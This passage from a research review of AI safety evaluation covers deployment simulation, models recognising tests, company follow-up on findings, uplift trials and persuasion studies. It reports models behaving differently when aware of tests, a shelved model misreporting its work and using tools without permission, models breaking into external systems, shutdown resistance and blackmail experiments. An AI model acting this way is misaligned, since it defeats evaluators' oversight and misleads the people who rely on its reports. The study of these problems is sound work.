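Sampling also limits the method, as it does any test for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 had sent just one message a week, misbehaviour at that rate would have occurred 2,500 times a week. OpenAI therefore still relies on expert attacks and targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

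Users may also change what they ask. The replayed messages were written to an older model, and a more capable one may attract requests that people would not have tried before. Rates of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical misbehaviour in the study, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions while they were in use.

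### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of a replayed conversation is that it doesn't look like a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use by showing it complete records of its own work and asking which of the two each came from. The tests ranged from maths and programming problems to scenarios designed to bring out deception. GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from each kind of test. It labelled only 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called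 "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. They found them in 1.2 percent of samples from one group of alignment tests, 26.8 percent from another, and 0.018 percent of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the work was much more common, at 62 to 76 percent in the alignment tests and 0.12 percent in real use.

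In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and the change in style could reveal to it that the conversation is simulated. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

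How much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is less clear. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes experiments in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed this awareness and less often when they added it. These results suggest that awareness makes models look safer in tests than they are in use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether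 the stated purpose was true or false. For instance, an agent that meets a warning might assume the testers want to see whether it can finish the job, and carry on when they want it to stop.

Both findings can be right, because a model that recognises that a test measures honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that mistakes the test's purpose may try to perform well in some other way. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score slightly.

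Test awareness seems to be increasing. According to the 2025 talk, it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one long training run. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's output mentioned tests much more often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research concluded this made its own tests of Astra less useful.

### Simulating agents

Agents are the hardest case for simulation. A single task can involve hundreds of steps that read files, change them or send requests over a network. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and building a copy of those systems is often impractical.

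Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools instead. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it did so only 11.6 percent of the time. This experiment drew on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees.

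The result shows that the simulation looks real to another model, but its forecasts could still be wrong. OpenAI already relies on the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on internal coding work, and *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Astra simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks and produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Comparing that figure with Astra's real work after release would show how far to trust it.

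### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally see users' private conversations with a company's models, so Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free use of the models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

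The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, they correctly identified which would misbehave less often, when guessing would give 50 percent. Companies usually hide their models' written reasoning from outsiders. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

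Public data worked much worse for behaviour related to agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely related to agents. The public conversations are old and short, and about two-thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things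 up.

An outside evaluator could run such a comparison today, but would struggle to tell how accurate it was. The error rates for WildChat come from checking the forecasts against OpenAI's private data. Nobody has published a similar check for other companies' models, and WildChat may work unusually well for OpenAI's models because the original conversations were with ChatGPT.

### The same reply to a different person

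Even a perfect forecast of a model's replies would not account for the people who receive them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

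Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". The same replies scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For example, a suggestion to save money by skipping meals could be harmless for a healthy student but dangerous for someone with diabetes.

Users might mention such details themselves, so the researchers added up to five of them to the questions. This didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the details as the most relevant to safety. The study was exploratory, and nobody systematically checked the scores against human experts' judgements. A judge that has read about a user's debts and illness may also mark a reply down too readily. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a judge that sees only the conversation can't take into account what the user left out.

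Other software can also change the effect of a reply. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One program looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second, from another supplier, classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Each program might pass its own test, possibly without any single company being able to see the whole sequence.

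Neumann and Singh's example is hypothetical, and they don't measure how often such cascades happen. However, Gringras's experiments with scaffolds have already shown that the software around a model can change its safety scores. OpenAI's main study left out programmers who build other products on OpenAI's models, so it can't detect these effects.

At best, this link in the causal chain produces a forecast of how often a model will misbehave in use. That rate is an intermediate outcome. Calculator hacking may hurt nobody if the sums are right, while one reply that encourages a user's paranoia could do lasting damage. A change in how often either happens doesn't show how many people are better or worse off. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update likewise describes how the model behaved towards its users, but not what happened to them.

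## From a finding to a decision and a remedy

Knowing how often a model will lie to its users doesn't make it lie less. For an evaluation to reduce harm by changing what the developer does, four things have to happen.

1. The finding reaches someone with the authority to delay the release or change the model.
2. That person does something they would not otherwise have done, such as postponing the launch or ordering a new safeguard.
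3. Testers check the remedy on the version that the public will use.
4. The remedy stays in place while the developer updates the product.

If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones had, only 41 percent of findings would lead to a lasting remedy.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Evaluators therefore have to persuade people who are also responsible for the company's revenue, but at least it is clear who those people are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority or numerical thresholds.

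### How often companies respond in public

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public signs that companies act on what outsiders find. They covered reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in stages.

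| Stage | Number | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations of leading AI models |
| Findings | 1,120 | Each distinct result in those reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | Significant risks without a specific, proportionate response from the company |

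Companies had therefore responded adequately, in public, to 25 of the 179 significant risks, or 14 percent. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A real repair would not count if the company made it quietly or announced it without crediting the testers.

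The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge what might be a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as trivial. Whether a response is proportionate is more a matter of opinion, so careful readers could disagree.

The study also found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can show

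A missing public record is weak evidence that a company did nothing. Describing a repair in detail can help attackers find another weakness, and admitting a fault can lead to a lawsuit. Sometimes even the engineers may not know which of several reports prompted a change.

If companies publicly credited half of their responses, the 25 documented ones would imply a total of about 50, or 28 percent of the significant risks. If they credited a quarter, the total would be about 100, or 56 percent. The public record alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

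*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, has the same problem. Its researchers gave 178 companies the chance to make corrections and still concluded that they had probably underestimated what companies do. They suggest interviewing companies and collecting incident reports as further evidence.

The Belfer sample may also miss the cases where testing works best. If outside testers privately report a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may never be published. UK AISI once published results for four leading models without naming them, so outsiders could not match the results to a company's response. On the other hand, some of the 25 documented responses may be fixes the company had already planned.

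An evaluator can get around some of these gaps by rerunning the original test. If the attack still works, the company has no effective remedy, whatever it did in private. If the attack now fails, something has improved, though perhaps not because of the report.

A small experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose testers find 40 minor weaknesses, report a random 20 to the developer, and hold back the rest for a month. If the developer has fixed 14 of the reported weaknesses and 6 of the others by the end of that month, reporting led to about 8 extra repairs. A repair to a reported weakness might also fix a similar unreported one, which would make reporting look less useful than it was. Testers should not hold back a weakness that could get people killed, but the method would be reasonable for milder ones.

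### A model that OpenAI did not release

Test results can stop a release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The company cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

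Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

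This is much stronger evidence than a public thank-you to testers, because OpenAI canceled a product launch and told its customers that a new model was less honest than the old one. Suppose a company would give such an explanation in 50% of cases where test results were the real reason for a cancellation and 5% of cases where they weren't. An evaluator who was initially 50% confident that the tests were the reason should then become about 91% confident. A rival explanation, such as the cost of running the model, would need separate evidence.

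OpenAI's own staff ran these tests, so the case shows little about the influence of outsiders. The Belfer study would not have counted it, because the finding was internal and came after the study's period ended in August. Zeff also calls it rare.

OpenAI had slowed another release that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Around the same time, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and improved its network controls and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28. An evaluator should count the pause separately, because it was a response to a damaging accident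 rather than to a test score.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers models that only employees use, and describes testing these models' alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour. Such checks still matter after the company cancels a model's public release, because the cancellation doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case supports OpenAI's reputation, but it also supports his worry, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone outside the company could have stopped the launch if its leaders had decided to go ahead.

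### Whether the remedy works and lasts

When a developer repairs a model instead of shelving it, someone has to test the repair. Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that UK AISI could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. A developer's own test is still some evidence, but confirming it would have required outsiders to check the released version.

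*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Suppose a protected model gives dangerous help in 2 of 100 attempts. If the unprotected model does so in 40, the safeguards prevent most of the dangerous answers, and a leak of the unprotected version would be serious. If the unprotected model also does so in 2, the safeguards have no measurable effect. The paper found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards already on, so they could rarely tell these cases apart.

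The second test also needs new prompts. If testers hand over 50 successful attacks and the developer trains the model to refuse those 50, repeating them will produce a perfect score. Fifty new attacks of the same kind would show whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness.

A repair can also weaken over time. A developer might set a filter to block 95 percent of dangerous biology questions, then loosen it three months later after students complain that it also blocks their homework, leaving it blocking only 70 percent. The original test report would still accurately describe the earlier filter, but not the current one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes repeated evaluations as essential for tracking how capabilities and safeguards change.

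### Routes that bypass the release decision

A finding can matter even if the developer never responds to it. The table lists three ways this could happen and the kind of evidence an evaluator might look for in each case.

| Route | How it could reduce harm | Evidence it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Developers fix weaknesses because they expect outsiders to look for them | Work plans that schedule repairs before an outside test; fewer weaknesses at companies that expect such tests |
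| Shared knowledge | Other developers, testers or governments use the method or the warning | A competitor fixes the same weakness; another laboratory adopts the test; a ministry changes its emergency plans |
| Public pressure | Customers, journalists or lawmakers make it costly to do nothing | Public criticism, then a change of policy whose internal records mention it |

Deterrence is particularly hard to detect in a study that starts from adverse findings, because a weakness that a developer fixes before the testers arrive never becomes one of the 211 adverse findings. An evaluation that finds no problems may have prompted the developer to fix them beforehand, or there may have been none to fix. Good results on an expected test could also mean that the developer prepared for that test and neglected everything else. Testing a few related topics without warning would help to distinguish general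 improvement from preparation for the test.

Sharing knowledge leaves more records. UK AISI argues that having more evaluators strengthens the science of testing, and that evaluations help governments prepare for new risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends pooling anonymous lessons from many evaluations, including common ways that systems fail. A developer could then check its own model for a weakness that testers found in a competitor's. To show that the pooled lessons led to a repair, an evaluator would still need evidence that the developer had read them and had not already known about the problem.

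The case for public pressure is mixed. Journalists and customers can easily compare companies using the Future of Life Institute's grades, but a company's grade may improve only because it published better documents. The Belfer study counted 40 findings with some uptake in policy, which suggests that policymakers pay attention, although they rarely turn a finding into a binding requirement.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a campaigner who has worked with the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that the theory of change behind evaluations is broken. According to the essay, ControlAI now rarely cites evaluation organisations and finds experts' warnings about extinction more useful. But when the group uses technical results, it tends to cite Anthropic's experiments on blackmail or a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down. Those are also tests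 of how models behave, so the essay is better evidence against particular organisations than against using test results to build public pressure.

The essay also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies. If a developer may release any model that outsiders haven't shown to be dangerous, a shortage of testers works in its favour. Whether testing causes this shift depends on what would happen without testing. If a government would otherwise have made developers prove that their models were safe, voluntary tests could do harm by making such a law seem unnecessary. If the government would have done nothing, testing didn't shift the burden, because companies never bore it.

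### What access gives outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need access to the model to find anything, and they often get little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on what evaluators can see of the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. Casper, the Belfer study's first author, also worked on this paper. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

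Better access makes a finding more reliable but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Evaluators also need to control the test and the report. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the prompts that an evaluator used on its model, so it could not train the model to pass them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which outsiders gave Google DeepMind their data and analyses. The company's own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports, so secret prompts would not have given the outsiders any control over the conclusions.

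Publication rights vary too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR could publish its Frontier Risk Report without the four participating companies' approval, but the report still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Other agreements may include an exit clause, which lets the developer keep adverse findings out of the public version and disclose only that a review took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, and the company could still use what it learned. But it removes public pressure when the findings are bad, and it would make any later count of adverse findings too low.

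Money can compromise independence as well. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were the developers' own. The same few outside organisations appeared across developers, and some received funding from the companies whose models they helped evaluate. This doesn't prove that anyone softened a result. An evaluator could look for bias by checking whether organisations that depend on a developer's money report fewer problems than others testing the same model.

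Public funding removes that conflict but can create another. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at a US government centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to an office of the White House. The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence, but it could also bring a warning to someone powerful sooner. Its effect would depend on what that office does with an inconvenient result.

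### How drug and aviation regulators compel follow-up

Drug companies in the United States have to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. If the FDA rejects an application, it lists the deficiencies, and the company can't sell the drug until it has resolved them. After approval, the FDA can order further studies, set deadlines for them and fine companies that fail to comply. The FDA can therefore act on a finding whether or not the company agrees.

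The process can still be slow. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer complete another trial. The results came out in 2019 and showed no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order airlines to fix a dangerous fault, and it is illegal to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. But a binding order prevents harm only if the remedy it requires works. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond to the fault. The order didn't require any change to the flight-control software. Four months later a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, while Boeing changed the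 software and the FAA's pilots tested it in flight.

AI evaluators have more in common with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents but can't order changes. When the board sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons for any refusal. The board then publicly tracks what happens.

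A similar rule for AI would fill in much of the record that Casper and colleagues found missing, though it would not force companies to make repairs. Each of the 154 findings would have a dated reply, even if some replies were refusals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each and when it is due, and then publish progress reports. The proposal for independent verification organisations would also let companies dispute a finding, because testers make mistakes too. The full report would go to an oversight body as well as to the company, so that someone outside the company could judge the repair even if a dangerous weakness were kept secret.

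## From model behaviour to harm: uplift and stand-in measures

When a developer repairs a model and the repair holds, whether anyone is safer depends on what people would have done with the answers the model no longer gives. A harmful answer usually leads to harm only if the person who gets it wants to use it, can act on it, and is not stopped by something else.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year that could help with fraud. One reader in 100 wants to defraud someone, and one in 20 of those needs the answer and can act on it. Banks stop four of the five attempts that follow, which leaves one successful fraud. A filter that removed half of the answers at random would halve the fraud, and so would banks stopping nine attempts in ten instead of eight. An evaluator who looks only at the chatbot can't tell how much fraud its answers lead to, because that also depends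 on the other barriers.

Some harms need fewer steps, as when an agent deletes a company's files or a reply feeds a user's paranoia.

The barriers also depend on who is trying to cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders already have access to a laboratory, and safeguards on a model do less to stop them. States gain relatively less because they start with so much, although a small improvement could have larger consequences.

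### Comparing people with and without a model

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers and governments increasingly cite human uplift studies in important decisions. These studies measure how much a model adds to what people can already do.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every trial compare three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. They measure uplift as a ratio:

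U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. They also divide the performance of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. A result above 1 means people with the model do better than either.

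A ratio can mislead without the success rates behind it. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 gives a ratio of 5. Raising it from 20 to 60 percent gives a ratio of 3 but produces 1,000 times as many extra successes per attempt.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Most trials compare people using a model with people using the internet, which shows what AI adds. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared a newer model with an older one on ordinary research work. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. An evaluator could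 use the same design for a dangerous skill, with a freely downloadable model as the baseline.

### The main trials

All of these trials use stand-in tasks, but the main 2026 trials differ in how close those tasks come to real action. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) had non-experts write attack plans, which experts scored. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

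The cybersecurity trial studied penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each tester an identical copy of a practice network to attack.

| Trial | People | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Random assignment to AI and internet or internet alone; eight weeks | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
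| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | AI or internet alone, partly by random assignment; up to 13 hours on a task | People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Three groups: AI from the start, AI on the second day, or internet alone | Uplift above the set threshold in one of four domains |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs | Random assignment within pairs; eight hours | Average score of 66 with AI and 27 without |

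### Four times better on paper and no better in the laboratory

The two trials of biology novices used models from roughly the same period but got very different results, partly because they measured different things. A novice can answer more questions correctly and still not finish a long sequence of practical steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing estimates from such different kinds of study.

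The laboratory trial also had very few successes to compare. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. When they pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they devised after seeing the data, they estimated that AI raised success 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the individual steps, even when they didn't finish.

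Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, and they give a fivefold improvement as an example. By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its handful of successes suggests, because its confidence interval excludes a fivefold improvement. But the interval includes a doubling, so a regulator who thinks a doubling would be dangerous still can't rule one out, even for the models of mid-2025.

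Some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials for one task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the practical work with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count. Manual skill was therefore a smaller barrier than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they identified, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

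The participants also didn't always get as much help from the models as they could have. In the written trial, models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, only one task had enough successes to check whether success was linked to AI use, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at it. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

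*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It concludes that a detailed description of how AI helps is more useful, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The notebooks support this view, since the success rates alone could not have shown why people failed. But some decisions are close to a yes or no. Whoever applies Meta's rule against releasing "High"-tier models, for example, needs to know how likely a trial was to miss a real effect.

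### Expert-level answers without uplift

Amazon's study distinguished the quality of a model's answers from how much they helped. In all four domains, experts rated a substantial share of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction. But the model improved people's plans enough to count as material uplift only in the radiological domain. In the other three, people with internet search did nearly as well, or the improvement didn't meet the study's criteria.

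Those criteria were strict. An improvement had to cover at least 10 percent of the scoring scale and remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more lenient corrections, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Looser criteria might have flagged more than one domain.

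Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters. When it repeated the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a rare published example of a finding, a remedy and a second test that uses the same human measure as the first. The evaluation still did not measure harm, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts could only estimate which ones would have worked.

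### When the model needs less help from the user

The penetration-testing results show how much a conclusion about uplift can depend on the measure. Uplift was about 2.5 by average score. The researchers also ran the model once on its own, and it scored 76, while testers who had its help averaged 66. From the scores alone, someone might conclude that working with testers lowered the model's performance.

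However, the model working alone never got past the outer part of the network. Of the testers with AI, 65 percent reached the internal part, compared with 15 percent of those without. An attacker who wants to steal a company's files usually has to get that far, so the share of testers who reach the internal part is a measure closer to harm than a score that also counts minor discoveries.

The trial also revealed a risk that its designers might have missed by measuring only success. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI took actions outside the area they had permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 without it. Even though such testers are trying to do a legitimate job, they could disrupt somebody else's system while working to improve the security of the company that hired them.

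Models may already be able to carry out some attacks without a skilled user. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the public versions. But it means a user's lack of skill offers little protection against this kind of attack if the safeguards fail. Biological attacks still require someone to do the laboratory work, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the barriers in one field resemble those in another.

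### What persuasion experiments leave out

Researchers can study persuasion without a stand-in task, because it is ethical to let a chatbot try to change someone's mind about a policy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than both groups, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

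Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into a causal chain of two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paying people to have the conversation guarantees the first step.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to build trust. Then they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups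 also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert argument.

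The difference arose partly because many people never received the message. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject.

Exposure can't explain most of the gap, though. If the whole covert effect came from the 60 percent who encountered the argument, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

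Timing may also exaggerate the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In a separate experiment on the same platform, a chatbot's effect on attitudes to social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22, more than six times the covert effect.

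Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. The field experiment suggests why, but doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless. It covered only one policy, and its confidence interval extends up to a shift of 3.7 points, which could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which users and regulators would notice more easily.

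A safety team that had only the result of the open conversation would have badly overestimated the effect of a chatbot that inserts its arguments during ordinary use. Trials on biology or fraud could lead to the same overestimate if they pay people to try hard, with a model's help, at a task few users would attempt.

### When a stand-in can replace the outcome

Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for the outcome that matters because they are quicker or easier to observe. For example, researchers can measure blood pressure within weeks of starting a trial, while counting strokes takes years. Kaur applies the idea to AI tests, noting that a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest.

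Predicting the outcome isn't enough to make a surrogate valid. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break his criteria down into four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
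3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

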